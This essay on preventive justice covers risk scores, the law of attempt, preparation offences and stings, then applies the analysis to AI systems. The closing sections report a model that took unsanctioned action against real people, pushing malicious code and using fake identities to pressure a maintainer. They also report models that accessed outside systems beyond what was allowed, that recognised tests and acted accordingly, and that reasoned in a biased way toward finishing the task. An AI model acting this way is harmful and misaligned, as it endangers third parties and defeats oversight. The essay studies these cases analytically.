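Such studies usually compare decisions before and after a change, and other things may have changed at the same time. Researchers in Wisconsin avoided this problem with the first randomised trial of a risk tool in a working court. The judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in a randomly chosen part of the trial's 1,891 cases and decided the rest without it.

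Judges who saw the assessment followed its advice about 70 per cent of the time. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, these judges' decisions still produced about as many false positives and false negatives as decisions made without it. The result comes from one simple tool in one place, so a better tool might reduce these errors.

A 2019 review of 22 observational studies found small falls in both imprisonment and reoffending where courts used risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. In laboratory experiments, people seldom change their minds because of a score. In one, participants revised their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice.

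Whether judges should override a tool depends on what they know that the tool doesn't take into account. Victoria Angelova and her colleagues studied 62 bail judges and found that about nine in ten made worse decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. The few who did better paid attention to aggravating circumstances and to violent charges involving an adult victim. The others tended to detain people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of behavior on release. The evidence is only suggestive because so few judges did better, but it supports letting judges depart from a score if they have to give a specific reason.

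### The European Union's ban

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI systems to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act's preamble cites the presumption of innocence and says that people should always be "judged on their actual behaviour". It gives nationality, place of residence, debt and type of car as examples of characteristics that should not be enough for such a prediction.

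The word "solely" makes the ban much narrower. The Act exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. Other tools that law enforcement authorities use to predict offending or reoffending count as "high-risk" under the Act, and are lawful if they meet requirements on data quality, human oversight and other matters. According to the preamble, the ban also does not cover tools used to detect company fraud from suspicious transactions or to help customs officers predict where smugglers have hidden drugs.

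A system that used Daniel's age and address to predict that he would commit burglary would therefore be illegal. A tool that helped detectives assess the evidence that he had committed a particular burglary could qualify for the exemption. A reoffending score for sentencing is harder to classify, because his shoplifting conviction is a verifiable fact about a crime, but not about the crime the score predicts. The Act also covers only AI systems, and its preamble excludes software that follows rules written entirely by people. A clerk who added up Daniel's seven points by hand would probably not be using an AI system.

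## How early the criminal law may step in: attempt, conspiracy and preparation

Courts can use a risk score to keep a defendant in jail or lengthen a burglar's sentence, but not to convict anyone of a crime. To convict someone before he has done any harm, a prosecutor normally has to prove that he intended a crime and acted on that intention. The traditional inchoate offences differ mainly in the act they require. Solicitation requires asking or encouraging someone else to commit the crime, whether or not that person agrees. Conspiracy requires agreeing with someone to commit it, and attempt requires going beyond preparation.

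A single plan can involve all of these offences. In June 1976 Vanessa Hodges asked Martin Allen to help her rob a bank in Brooklyn, which was solicitation. When he agreed, it became a conspiracy. Three days later they drove to the bank with a sawn-off shotgun. Nobody had taken any money or threatened anyone, but the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld convictions for attempted robbery in *United States v. Jackson* (1977).

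The required intention also varies. Under the Model Penal Code, a conspirator must want the crime to happen, but English law can require less. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 9 Interactive key cases*, the House of Lords upheld a conspirator's conviction without proof that he intended the crime to be committed. It was enough that he knew what the plan involved and meant to play some part in it.

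The law has good reasons to wait for an act. Many people imagine crimes they would never commit, and officials who punished thoughts would have to guess at them. Someone who has only thought about a robbery can also drop the idea without having endangered anyone. A disposition is an even weaker basis for punishment, because the person may not have decided to do anything. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the US Supreme Court struck down a law that made it a crime to be addicted to narcotics, partly because a person could be guilty without ever having used drugs in the state.

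The law cannot wait until the harm is done, because it would then be too late to protect the victim. Also, someone who shoots at a person and misses has made the same choice as someone who hits. Weisberg (2015), in *The Story of Rizzo*, explains that courts deciding when preparation becomes attempt have mixed together several questions: how close the act came to the harm, how likely the crime was if nobody had interrupted it, and how much conduct they need to confirm other evidence of the person's intent.

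### Looking for a man with a payroll

On 14 January 1927, Charles Rizzo and three other men, two of them armed, drove around the Bronx looking for Charles Rao, who was supposed to be carrying a payroll of about $1,200. They tried the bank and several building sites. Two police officers began to follow them, and when Rizzo jumped out of the car and ran into a building, the police arrested all four. Rao was not there, and apparently nobody had yet withdrawn the money from the bank.

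In *People v. Rizzo* (1927), the New York Court of Appeals had no doubt that Rizzo meant to commit robbery "if he got the chance", but it reversed his conviction for attempted robbery. The court held that an attempt must come so near to the crime that, in all reasonable probability, the crime would have happened without the interruption. It compared Rizzo and his companions to would-be burglars still searching the streets for the building they plan to break into. An intention to rob if the chance arises is close to a disposition to rob, and the court would not treat it as an attempt until the men had at least found their victim.

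How close the men came to committing the crime depended partly on luck. Weisberg reports that Rao arrived at the building site just after the arrests. If he had come a little earlier, or the police had been slower, the men might have needed only to pull out their guns. A rule like this gives the police a reason to delay an arrest until someone is in danger. Mississippi's supreme court had made that objection in 1908, in the case of a man who took a loaded gun and went to wait for an enemy who never came.

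### The substantial step

The Model Penal Code requires a "substantial step" towards the crime that strongly corroborates the person's criminal purpose. Its drafters wanted courts to consider what the person had already done rather than what he still had to do. The step can be, for example, searching for the intended victim, looking over the scene, or carrying equipment there that has no lawful use in the circumstances. Rizzo's gang had searched for their victim, so a jury applying the Code could have convicted them.

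The facts of the Brooklyn robbery case leave more room for the two tests to give different results. On 14 June, Hodges, Allen and their driver, Robert Jackson, reached the bank too late to catch the manager opening up. They recruited another man, William Scott, and came back. Allen checked the bank for cameras, and Jackson covered the number plate with cardboard. Scott then reported that there were customers inside, so they put the robbery off for a week and went to buy stockings and gloves. The police arrested Hodges on 18 June for a different robbery, and she told the FBI about the plan. On 21 June the three men returned, waited near the bank, noticed the FBI agents and drove off. The agents stopped them and found two loaded shotguns, handcuffs and masks.

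No court applied the *Rizzo* test to these facts, so the middle column is an estimate.

| What the group had done | Near enough under *Rizzo*? | Substantial step under the Code? |
|---|---|---|
| 11 June: Hodges and Allen agree on the robbery | No | No, but it is already a conspiracy |
| 14 June, morning: they arrive armed but too late | Probably not | Probably |
| 14 June, later: they check for cameras, disguise the car, then leave | Doubtful, since nobody interrupted them | Yes |
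| 21 June: they wait near the bank and flee from the FBI | Arguable | Yes |

The clearest difference is over the later visit on 14 June. The robbers left of their own accord, so it is hard to say that the robbery would have happened without an interruption. But the Second Circuit reasoned that they had reaffirmed their purpose by postponing the robbery, and that buying the stockings and gloves did not weaken the evidence of that purpose. It also thought that their return on 21 June, after they had learned of Hodges's arrest, suggested determination. The court treated each of these facts as evidence of a firm purpose, whereas under *Rizzo* postponing a robbery only puts it further from completion. Even so, the trial judge had called the question of attempt "a close one".

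The drafters said their substantial-step test would allow "the apprehension of dangerous persons at an earlier stage". A jury using the test does not have to decide whether the person would have gone through with the crime, even though the drafters' aim sounds like prevention based on a forecast. Juries therefore convict some people who would have lost their nerve. The *Rizzo* test does require that prediction, although it appears to be more about conduct. This makes the substantial-step test closer to Ferzan's requirement of a culpable plan than to a risk score.

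The other danger is that proof of purpose may come from unreliable sources. The prosecution in *Rizzo* relied heavily on statements the men gave at the police station. Rizzo, who was already bleeding from a blow with a blackjack, said that officers hit him again there. The Code's drafters considered a stricter rule, under which the conduct must itself reveal the criminal intention. This would protect people from false confessions and lying informers, but it would also protect a poisoner whose purchases looked innocent. The drafters instead required conduct that corroborates the criminal purpose, and federal courts still use their approach. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction *9.4 Attempted Bank Robbery (18 U.S.C. § 2113)* requires jurors to find a substantial step beyond a reasonable doubt.

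### Turning back

Someone who has taken a substantial step has already committed an attempt, but under the Model Penal Code he can still be acquitted if he gives up the crime completely and voluntarily. Stopping because the crime has become harder, or because he is now more likely to be caught, does not count as voluntary. He has not given up completely if he is waiting for a better time or has chosen a similar victim. The Brooklyn robbers could not use the defence for their attempt on 14 June, because they had only postponed their plan.

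Two men planning a robbery each reach the door of a shop with a gun in his pocket and then walk away. One is ashamed of himself, and the other has noticed a police car. Their conduct is the same, and neither has hurt anyone, but only the man who is ashamed would be acquitted under the Model Penal Code. The distinction seems to depend on what each man's retreat reveals about him. The police car stopped the other man without making him less willing to rob the shop, so he may come back tomorrow.

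The defence can also be explained as an incentive, since a promise of acquittal gives people a reason to stop while they still can. Someone who has just seen a police car already has a reason to stop, so he doesn't need the incentive. This explanation fits the rule fairly well, although few robbers can know that the defence exists. English law has no such defence. Once someone has done an act that is "more than merely preparatory", he is guilty of an attempt, and remorse can only reduce his sentence. The English rule is more consistent with the idea that courts punish people for what they did.

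### A suitcase of snuff

An attempt that could never have succeeded raises the same question. In the House of Lords case *Regina -v- Shivpuri* (1986), a man had agreed to receive a suitcase of smuggled drugs and pass them on for £1,000. Customs officers arrested him with one of the packages. He confessed, believing he had been handling heroin or cannabis, but laboratory tests showed that the powder was snuff or something equally harmless.

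A year earlier, the same court had acquitted a woman who bought a video recorder believing it was stolen. The case proceeded on the assumption that it was not stolen, and the majority called her purchase "objectively innocent". Lord Bridge, who had written one of the main opinions for that majority, said in *Shivpuri* that he had been wrong, because every failed attempt is innocent if one ignores what the person intended. A man who stabs a bolster attempts murder if he believes it is his enemy, but commits no crime if he knows it is a bolster. The Lords overruled their earlier decision and upheld Shivpuri's convictions.

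American courts had tried to separate factual impossibility, such as reaching into an empty pocket, from legal impossibility, such as receiving goods that are no longer legally stolen because the police have recovered them. They usually convicted when the impossibility was factual and acquitted when it was legal. Weisberg rejects the distinction, arguing that almost any failed crime looks impossible if described narrowly enough. For example, robbing Rao at the building site was impossible while he was somewhere else. The Model Penal Code and English law avoid this problem by judging people on the facts as they believed them to be.

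*Shivpuri* is the best evidence that the law of attempt judges the person, since nothing Shivpuri carried could have hurt anyone. But a general willingness to break the law is not enough. Someone who insults a mayor in the mistaken belief that this is a crime has shown such willingness, yet he has attempted no crime, because what he meant to do is legal. The Code also lets a court reduce the sentence for an attempt that was bound to fail, such as one by witchcraft, if neither the conduct nor the person is a danger to the public. A man who tries to kill with a spell might buy a gun next time, so the court also has to consider whether he is dangerous.

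The rule depends heavily on what people admit to believing. The Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, had thought nobody would prosecute a buyer like the woman with the video recorder, but the police and prosecutors did.

### Offences of possession and preparation

Legislatures can avoid the argument about where attempt begins by making an earlier stage a separate crime, as they do with possession offences. Someone who keeps burglar's tools or an unlicensed gun in a drawer may already be guilty, even though the objects have harmed nobody. Some of these offences require an intention to do harm, and others require only possession. Possession alone is easier to prove, but punishing it catches people who never planned anything. Britain has recently added an offence that requires intention. The government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* lists a new crime of possessing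 a bladed article with intent to cause harm, and the Act became law on 29 April 2026, according to the Open University's *Crime and Policing Act receives royal assent*.

Section 5 of the UK's *Terrorism Act 2006* goes further. A person who intends to commit acts of terrorism, or to help someone else commit them, commits an offence if he engages in "any conduct in preparation" for doing so. He need not have a particular attack in mind. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

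The official notes to the *Terrorism Act 2006* explain that Parliament wanted to close a gap left by the crimes of attempt and conspiracy. Attempt requires more than preparation, conspiracy requires an agreement, and both require a specific offence. A man who worked alone and had not yet chosen a target could therefore collect materials for months without committing either crime. Lowe, in *Preparation of Terrorist Acts Section 5 Terrorism Act 2006*, emphasises that investigators can now consider arresting him while he is still preparing, which serves their main aim of preventing the attack.

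This argument is strong when the last stage before the crime is short and the harm would be very large. Police can follow armed robbers to a bank and arrest them outside, as the FBI did in Brooklyn, but they may have only seconds to stop a man who has put on a suicide vest. Prosecution also has advantages over the control orders that Britain once used for terrorism suspects, because the state must prove its case to a jury beyond a reasonable doubt.

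Andrew Ashworth and the legal scholar Lucia Zedner criticise offences like this in their book *Preventive Justice* (2014). They accept that the state has a duty to protect people from harm, but they think an offence is harder to justify the further it reaches back from the harm. Like Morse, they stress that the person can still change his mind. His conduct may also be ordinary, such as buying a rucksack or looking at a map, in which case the jury has to rely mostly on what it believes about his intentions.

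The man who bought bomb chemicals and left them in his garage for four months was guilty under section 5 on the day he bought them, provided a jury was sure that he already intended an attack. The section gives no defence to someone who abandons his plan, so he would still be guilty if he burned the plan and poured the chemicals away, although a judge would presumably give him a shorter sentence. On Duff's account, the state could treat him as having embarked on a criminal enterprise, but that would not justify a life sentence for the purchase. Ashworth and Zedner's criticism is more convincing about the maximum penalty and the lack of a defence for abandoning the plan than about the power to arrest him.

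The Home Office's *Operation of police powers under the Terrorism Act 2000 and subsequent legislation* (2026) records 3,867 terrorism-related arrests in Great Britain in the year to June 2026, up from 234 the year before. Novara Media's *UK Terrorism Arrests up 1,553% Since Palestine Action Ban* (2026) reports that 94 per cent of the year's arrests were linked to the ban on Palestine Action, a direct-action protest group. That leaves about 230 other arrests, close to the ten-year median of 238 for all terrorism-related arrests. The record total is therefore not evidence of a surge in plots, and it does not measure how often prosecutors use section 5. The number of people in custody for terrorism and connected offences has also reached a record, at 275.

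Ministers have wanted to extend the same approach beyond terrorism. According to the BBC's *New criminal offence to target violence-obsessed suspects earlier*, Yvette Cooper, then home secretary, announced plans in 2025 for an offence of preparing a mass killing without an ideological motive. She did so after Axel Rudakubana murdered three girls in Southport. It is hard to see why someone who plans to kill children should be less liable to prosecution because he has no ideology. But an ideology sometimes helps to prove what a person's preparations were for, and without one the jury has even less evidence of his purpose.

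### Stings as staged occasions

In an undercover sting, the police deal with the problem of proof by giving the suspect an opportunity to commit the crime while they watch, so that he can reveal his disposition by his actions.

In some stings, agents only observe a plan that already exists. In a case the Second Circuit decided shortly before *Jackson*, the FBI gave an informer a car fitted with recording equipment, and he drove his old accomplices around as they prepared to rob a bank. They stole ski masks and surgical gloves and chose the target. Agents arrested them as they reached for the car doors. The informer's presence made the robbery very unlikely to succeed, but it left little doubt about what the others intended.

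In other stings, the government also supplies the idea for the crime. In 2009 an FBI informer offered James Cromitie, a poor man living in Newburgh, New York, as much as $250,000 to take part in a bomb plot. Cromitie and three other men planted fake bombs, which the FBI had provided, outside synagogues in the Bronx. A jury rejected their claim of entrapment, and each received 25 years in prison. In 2023 and 2024 the judge who had sentenced them ordered their early release and severely criticized the government's part in the plot.

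The larger the temptation in a sting, the weaker the evidence that the person arrested was already dangerous. Suppose an informer approaches 100 people, 5 of whom would sooner or later have committed such a crime anyway. If he makes a plain offer, perhaps 4 of those 5 and 1 of the other 95 accept, so four out of five people arrested were already dangerous. If he adds a fortune and months of persuasion, all 5 may accept, but so may 20 of the others, and then only one in five was. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to risk tools.

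In US federal courts, the entrapment defence depends on whether the government induced the crime and whether the defendant was already disposed to commit it. If he raises the issue, the prosecution must prove his predisposition beyond a reasonable doubt, and can use his record to do so. Few other issues in a criminal trial directly concern what kind of person the defendant was.

The Supreme Court has sometimes demanded good evidence that a defendant was already willing to commit the crime. In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), an informer met a man who was being treated for addiction and repeatedly begged him for drugs until he gave in. The Court held that the man's two drug convictions, five and nine years old, did not prove he had been ready to sell. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents spent more than two years sending letters from invented organisations to a Nebraska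 farmer before he ordered child pornography. He had bought similar magazines when they were legal. The Court reversed his conviction because the government had not shown that he was willing to break the law before its agents first approached him.

English courts put more weight on what the police did. Under *R v Looseley* (2001), a judge can stop a prosecution if officers did more than offer an ordinary opportunity to commit the crime, and a suspect's predisposition does not make improper police conduct acceptable. This seems the safer rule, because a jury that knows a man accepted an offer will easily believe he was always willing. However, the rule also lets some people who were already willing go free.

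### The penalty for failure

Two men shoot at their enemies with equal skill and determination. One kills his target, and the other misses because a bird flies into the path of the bullet. Most people would punish the killer more, although the two men differ only in luck.

Jurisdictions differ on whether to punish attempts as severely as completed crimes. Weisberg reports that American states generally punish attempts less, often with about half the sentence. Open Casebook's *Attempt* shows that New York grades most attempts one class below the completed offence. The federal bank robbery statute, by contrast, sets the same 20-year maximum for robberies and attempts, and Allen received concurrent ten-year terms for the two occasions when he took nothing. The Model Penal Code also grades attempts the same as completed crimes, except for the most serious felonies.

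People who base punishment on culpability favour equal penalties for the man who shoots and misses and the man who hits, since both made the same choice. People who want to incapacitate the dangerous usually agree, because the man who missed is as likely to shoot again as the man who hit, and perhaps more likely if his enemy is still alive. The case for a lighter penalty after a miss depends on the idea that a person is responsible for the harm he causes as well as for what he tries to do. Some also defend it on practical grounds, because a man who faces the full penalty after missing has less reason not to fire again.

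The philosopher David Lewis proposed a different defence in "The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance" (1989). He imagined a court that makes everyone convicted of attempted murder draw straws. Those who draw a short straw are executed and the rest go free, with each offender's chance of death matching the risk he imposed on his victim. Equally guilty offenders would receive the same punishment, exposure to that risk. Lewis then argued that existing law already works like this lottery, except that the outcome of the crime serves as the draw, and the offender loses if the victim dies.

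Both gunmen faced the same chance of the heavier penalty, so this answers the most obvious complaint, that the law treats equally guilty people unequally. It also explains why a half-hearted attempt with little prospect of success should carry less risk of a severe sentence. But Lewis did not claim to have shown that the practice is just. He was unsure whether an open lottery would be fair, and thought the disguised one was hard to defend if an open one would be unfair.

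His account fits impossible attempts badly. A man who stabs a bolster, believing it is his enemy, exposes no one to a risk of death, so a lottery matched to the real risk would give him no chance of the heavier penalty, however firmly he meant to kill. A court could instead match the lottery to the risk he thought he was imposing. But the outcome of the crime could not then decide the penalty, because the stabbing could not kill anyone, and the court would have to hold a separate lottery, for example by drawing straws.

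## Whether the legal precedent carries over to AI systems

The cases so far have all involved human beings. In *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, Alexander and Simon (2026) argue that the law of quarantine, commitment and pretrial detention could one day apply to some AI systems. (Heather Alexander is not the Alexander who writes with Ferzan.) Critics such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, fear that giving AI systems rights would make it harder to switch off a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon reply that human beings have rights too, and the law still confines some of them for what they might do.

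They do not claim that any current system is a person, and they take no position on whether anyone should build one that is. They say that a ban on building such systems may be the best plan, but that the law should have another plan ready in case someone builds one anyway.

### A suspension with a hearing

Their argument depends on the difference between a kill-switch, which destroys a system, and an off-switch, which stops it but preserves everything needed to resume it where it left off. They assume that an AI person would have a right to "continuity of existence", similar to a human's right to life. Suspension would leave that right intact and take away only the system's liberty, which the law already restricts for humans. A suspended system would experience nothing, whereas a detained man lives through his detention and loses those years. A court that must choose the least restrictive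 adequate measure could therefore approve suspension based on predicted danger more easily than deletion.

Alexander and Simon also say that a suspended system gives up no future opportunities. This seems too strong, because a man who slept for ten years without ageing would still have missed his daughter's childhood. But he would have lost less than a man who spent those ten years awake in a cell.

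Under the proposed procedure, a trusted AI monitor that is not itself a person would follow published rules to suspend an AI person that showed certain signs of danger. AI persons would also promise to report themselves if they noticed themselves developing dangerous goals. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restore the suspended system. Because the system would be unconscious, an agent it had chosen in advance would usually represent it, and would presumably receive notice of the case on its behalf. The system could appeal, and the board would have to review the suspension at regular intervals. At each review, the government might have to show that no new technique could make the system safe without harming its autonomy.

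Alexander and Simon rely on *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure is enough. The US Supreme Court weighed the person's interest, the government's interest, and the risk of a mistake together with the value of further safeguards. It let officials stop disability payments before holding a full hearing. The decision supports suspending an AI system first and hearing its case afterwards, but only if suspension does the system as little harm as Alexander and Simon think.

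They concede that predicting which AI persons are dangerous, before any of them has done harm, "may be the most controversial part" of their scheme. They point out that the law already uses such predictions in COMPAS scores, no-fly lists and the commitment statutes that the Supreme Court upheld in *Hendricks*. They think these precedents strongly suggest that a system with due process is possible.

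### What the human precedents require besides a forecast

Most of these precedents require more than a prediction, so they give only limited support for judging AI systems by predicted dangerousness alone. The defendants in *Salerno* faced serious criminal charges. Kansas could commit Hendricks only because he had a mental abnormality as well as a history of sexual offences. Wisconsin's supreme court let judges see COMPAS scores but not use them to decide whether to imprison someone. Of the kinds of confinement that Alexander and Simon cite, only quarantine applies to a competent adult who has done nothing wrong, and a medical test or the end of the incubation period usually settles whether that person is still a danger.

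Alexander and Simon suggest that an AI person might need to be able to reason, take responsibility for its actions, keep promises and act on moral principles. Morse would consider such a being responsible and let the state confine it only for what it had done. His view would make it easier to justify confining a system without moral self-control, as it does for a dangerous person with a serious disorder, but Alexander and Simon doubt that such a system would be a person at all. Their criteria therefore make the problem harder, because the systems entitled to a hearing would also have the strongest case against being suspended because of a prediction.

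The promise to self-report might help with this. An AI person that detected a dangerous goal in itself and concealed it would arguably have done something culpable, and if it also meant to act on the goal, Ferzan might let the state step in. But the scheme would also suspend a system that reported itself as promised, so the system would have the same reason to keep quiet as a prisoner talking to a psychologist. Alexander and Simon answer that a credible guarantee of reversible, reviewable suspension would make accepting suspension much less bad for the system than it would otherwise be, and plausibly less bad than resisting it. That might work, but only if the systems trust the guarantee.

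Alexander and Simon do not say how probable the harm must be to justify suspension. Under the threshold formula for pretrial detention, the answer depends on how much harm suspension does. If suspension harms dangerous and harmless systems equally, and that harm is a hundredth of the harm from a wrongful release, the threshold is 1 per cent. A board could then suspend 99 harmless systems for every dangerous one. This might be acceptable for a week, but the harm from suspension grows with each renewal, and Alexander and Simon accept that a permanent suspension is equivalent to deletion.

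Suspension could become permanent without anyone deciding it should, as confinement has for many detainees in Minnesota's sex-offender programme. Unlike those detainees, a suspended system could not build a record of good behaviour, so its agent would have to wait for researchers to find a remedy. Alexander and Simon suggest that the law might require the government to fund that research every year, which would probably help the system more than another hearing on the same evidence.

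### If the systems can be wronged

Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims examine the conflict more generally in "Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?" (*Philosophical Studies*, 2025). Developers constrain, deceive, watch and alter AI systems to make them safe. Treating humans or animals this way would raise serious moral questions, and the same questions would arise if AI systems had moral standing. Long, Sebo and Sims find a moderately strong tension between protecting people from AI systems and treating the systems well, and they recommend looking for measures that do both.

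In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers, and describe what making her safe might involve. A summary of the paper, also titled *AI alignment vs AI ethical treatment*, lists ten wrongs that her makers would have to avoid, including wrongful confinement, surveillance, deception, brainwashing and destruction. Bradley and Saad do not think it impossible to avoid them all, but they see a strong presumption against creating such systems and would delay their development until the ethical problems are resolved.

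Due process would answer only some of these objections. A fair hearing might justify confining Emma, but not deceiving her beforehand. Alexander and Simon compare compulsory retraining to the psychiatric treatment that courts can impose on human patients, and expect it to be controversial. Retraining could go further than most psychiatric treatment, because it might replace the goals and values that made the system the individual it was. The board would then have kept its promise to restart the system, but it would be unclear whether the restarted system was the same individual.

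The two proposals also protect different systems. Bradley and Saad hold that a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. Alexander and Simon would require much more for personhood. They note that many countries protect animals as sentient beings without treating them as persons, and their approach leaves room for similar protection of AI systems. But under their scheme, a system that might suffer but could not keep a promise would have no right to a hearing, even if someone planned to delete it.

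### If the systems are products

On the opposing view, an AI system without moral standing is a product, and the law of commitment does not apply to it. The closer precedent is testing before sale. In the United States, a company must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, and an aircraft manufacturer needs approval for a new design. The government does not have to prove that the drug or the aircraft is dangerous. Regulators sometimes hold back a safe drug by mistake, which can seriously harm patients and cost the manufacturer a great deal, but the drug itself is not wronged because it has no moral standing.

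This seems the better comparison for systems that have no interests of their own. Alexander and Simon accept that switching off an object takes less legal paperwork. They worry, on practical grounds, that advanced systems might cooperate less with people who can delete them at will. That could be a reason to give some future systems rights, but it is a weak reason to look to *Hendricks* for guidance on present ones. They also point out that a state can already dissolve the companies it creates, so a system with only corporate legal personality would raise no special problem.

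Product testing is also an imperfect model, because an AI system, unlike a drug, may be able to tell that it is being tested. A short trial may also miss what a system does over long periods of use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model whose most worrying behaviour appeared only after the initial tests, while the company was monitoring its staff's use of the model. The institute concludes that testing before release is necessary but cannot be the main form of control, and it favours releasing models in stages and renewing their authorisation repeatedly. Regulators also monitor drugs after they go on sale, so the institute's recommendations support extending the comparison with products rather than abandoning it.

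### Replaying the July 2026 test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven models a hacking exercise on a simulated network. It deliberately left them connected to the internet and switched off the developers' misuse filters. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the 122 runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting real-world harm.

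Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs. These nine runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

A court can't rerun a crime with one fact changed to see whether the defendant would still commit it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, did something close to this. They took the record of the worst run up to just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited the model's summary of its work so far, and let it continue in a simulation. The edits inserted up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, or that the internet connection was real.

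With all 16 edits, Mythos 5 continued the attack every time. Yet after about four edits, when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. A lack of information therefore does not explain the attacks very well. Courts rarely get evidence this good about a person's disposition.

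Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 other simulated hacking exercises. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of its runs. The figure was 32 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 8 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8, 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1 per cent or less for the other four.

A low rate of attempted attacks does not always mean that a model is safe. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but when it stopped short, its written reasoning mostly referred to practical obstacles. A prisoner's good behaviour may similarly be due to confinement. Claude Opus 5 also stopped almost every time, but mainly because it reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, which is better evidence of a safe disposition.

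### Which mistakes replay can prevent

The biggest obstacle to checking forecasts about people is that nobody sees what a detainee would have done if released. Testers of AI models don't face this obstacle, because they can run a copy of a restricted model without the restrictions and watch what it does. Meyerson's objection to judging a man by what other people did is also weaker for AI models, since the evidence comes from other runs of the same model.

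The low base rate of violence, which makes most predictions that someone will be violent wrong, also matters less for AI systems. A judge has to infer future violence from an arrest record, but testers can observe a model's harmful conduct directly. And while a person flagged as dangerous either commits the crime or doesn't, a model may do the same kind of task a million times. If it attacked someone in one task out of 10,000, it would carry out about a hundred attacks. Few people would call restricting that model a false positive, even though almost all of its runs would be harmless.

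Rare behaviour is still easy to miss. If a model attacks in 1 per cent of runs, there is about a 5 per cent chance that 300 independent runs will show no attack. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 30,000 runs without an attack.

Testers can also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in ordinary use, as police can do to a person with a very tempting sting. In some of the July runs, a mistake in the instructions implied that the task had no permitted solution. UK AISI thinks this may have encouraged the unsanctioned actions but does not fully explain them, because some occurred in runs with correct instructions. All these tests involved hacking exercises, so they provide little evidence of how the models would behave in other work.

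The hardest problem is that a model may recognise a test, which can mislead testers in either direction. A model that concludes its victims are fictional may attack them even though it would have left real people alone, producing a false positive. In 89 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, so its 32 per cent figure is hard to interpret. A model that suspects someone is testing its conduct may behave well only for the test, producing a false negative.

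Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but the possibility of such a test came up much more often in their reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell whether the models have improved or become better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about the explanation.

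The finding against Mythos 5 is more secure. Its reasoning mentioned a possible test of its conduct in only 2 per cent of runs, although it identified such a test 45 per cent of the time when the researchers asked afterwards what the exercise was for. Replay is therefore better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. A clean result deserves little weight if the model knows it is in a test, just as a prisoner's good behaviour in front of a parole board does.

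If the system were a person, replay would also raise the moral questions that Bradley and Saad describe. Testers would have to deceive and watch it, perhaps thousands of times, to find out whether they could fairly suspend it. Some AI persons might also be impossible to replay. Alexander and Simon think that a lasting identity, one of their possible criteria for personhood, may be easiest to establish in robots whose memory nobody can back up. Courts might then have poorer evidence about the systems with the strongest claim to a hearing than about other systems.

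### Capability, test conduct and real incidents

A restriction can also be based on what a model can do, regardless of what it tends to do. In April 2026, Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. Airbus Protect (2026), a security company, attributes this to the model's claimed ability to carry out complex attacks, and says the model was the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. But UK AISI found that it could not complete another exercise, which focused on industrial systems.

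Restricting a model based on its capability alone would make sense even if the model never did anything its users had not asked for. Such a restriction resembles a licensing rule for explosives, which controls who may have dynamite and doesn't depend on a prediction about the dynamite itself. Preventive detention is a poor precedent for it, because the law does not detain a locksmith just because he could burgle houses. Defending the restriction requires evidence that the model's ability is real and that other people might misuse it.

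Conduct in a test, like conduct in a sting, is evidence of disposition, with the weaknesses already described. Real incidents are usually stronger evidence, because real people or systems were the targets. The July case was both a test and a real incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four others, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during hacking exercises. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to reach an outside system, so the risk can't be estimated as four in 481 million.

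In all four cases, the instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had connected the model to the real internet. This reverses the facts of *Shivpuri*, in which an English court judged a man on his mistaken belief that harmless powder was an illegal drug. By the same reasoning, someone who stabs a man he believes is a bolster has not attempted murder, though he may be guilty of a lesser crime if he was careless.

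Mythos 5 had less excuse in July, because nobody had told it that the maintainer was simulated. It concluded this on grounds that Järviniemi and colleagues consider invalid. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although human programmers use such files too. The researchers identified 15 types of bad argument in the models' answers about the maintainer, all of which favoured the conclusion that he was simulated. They suspect that the model's reasoning was biased towards conclusions that would let it finish the task.

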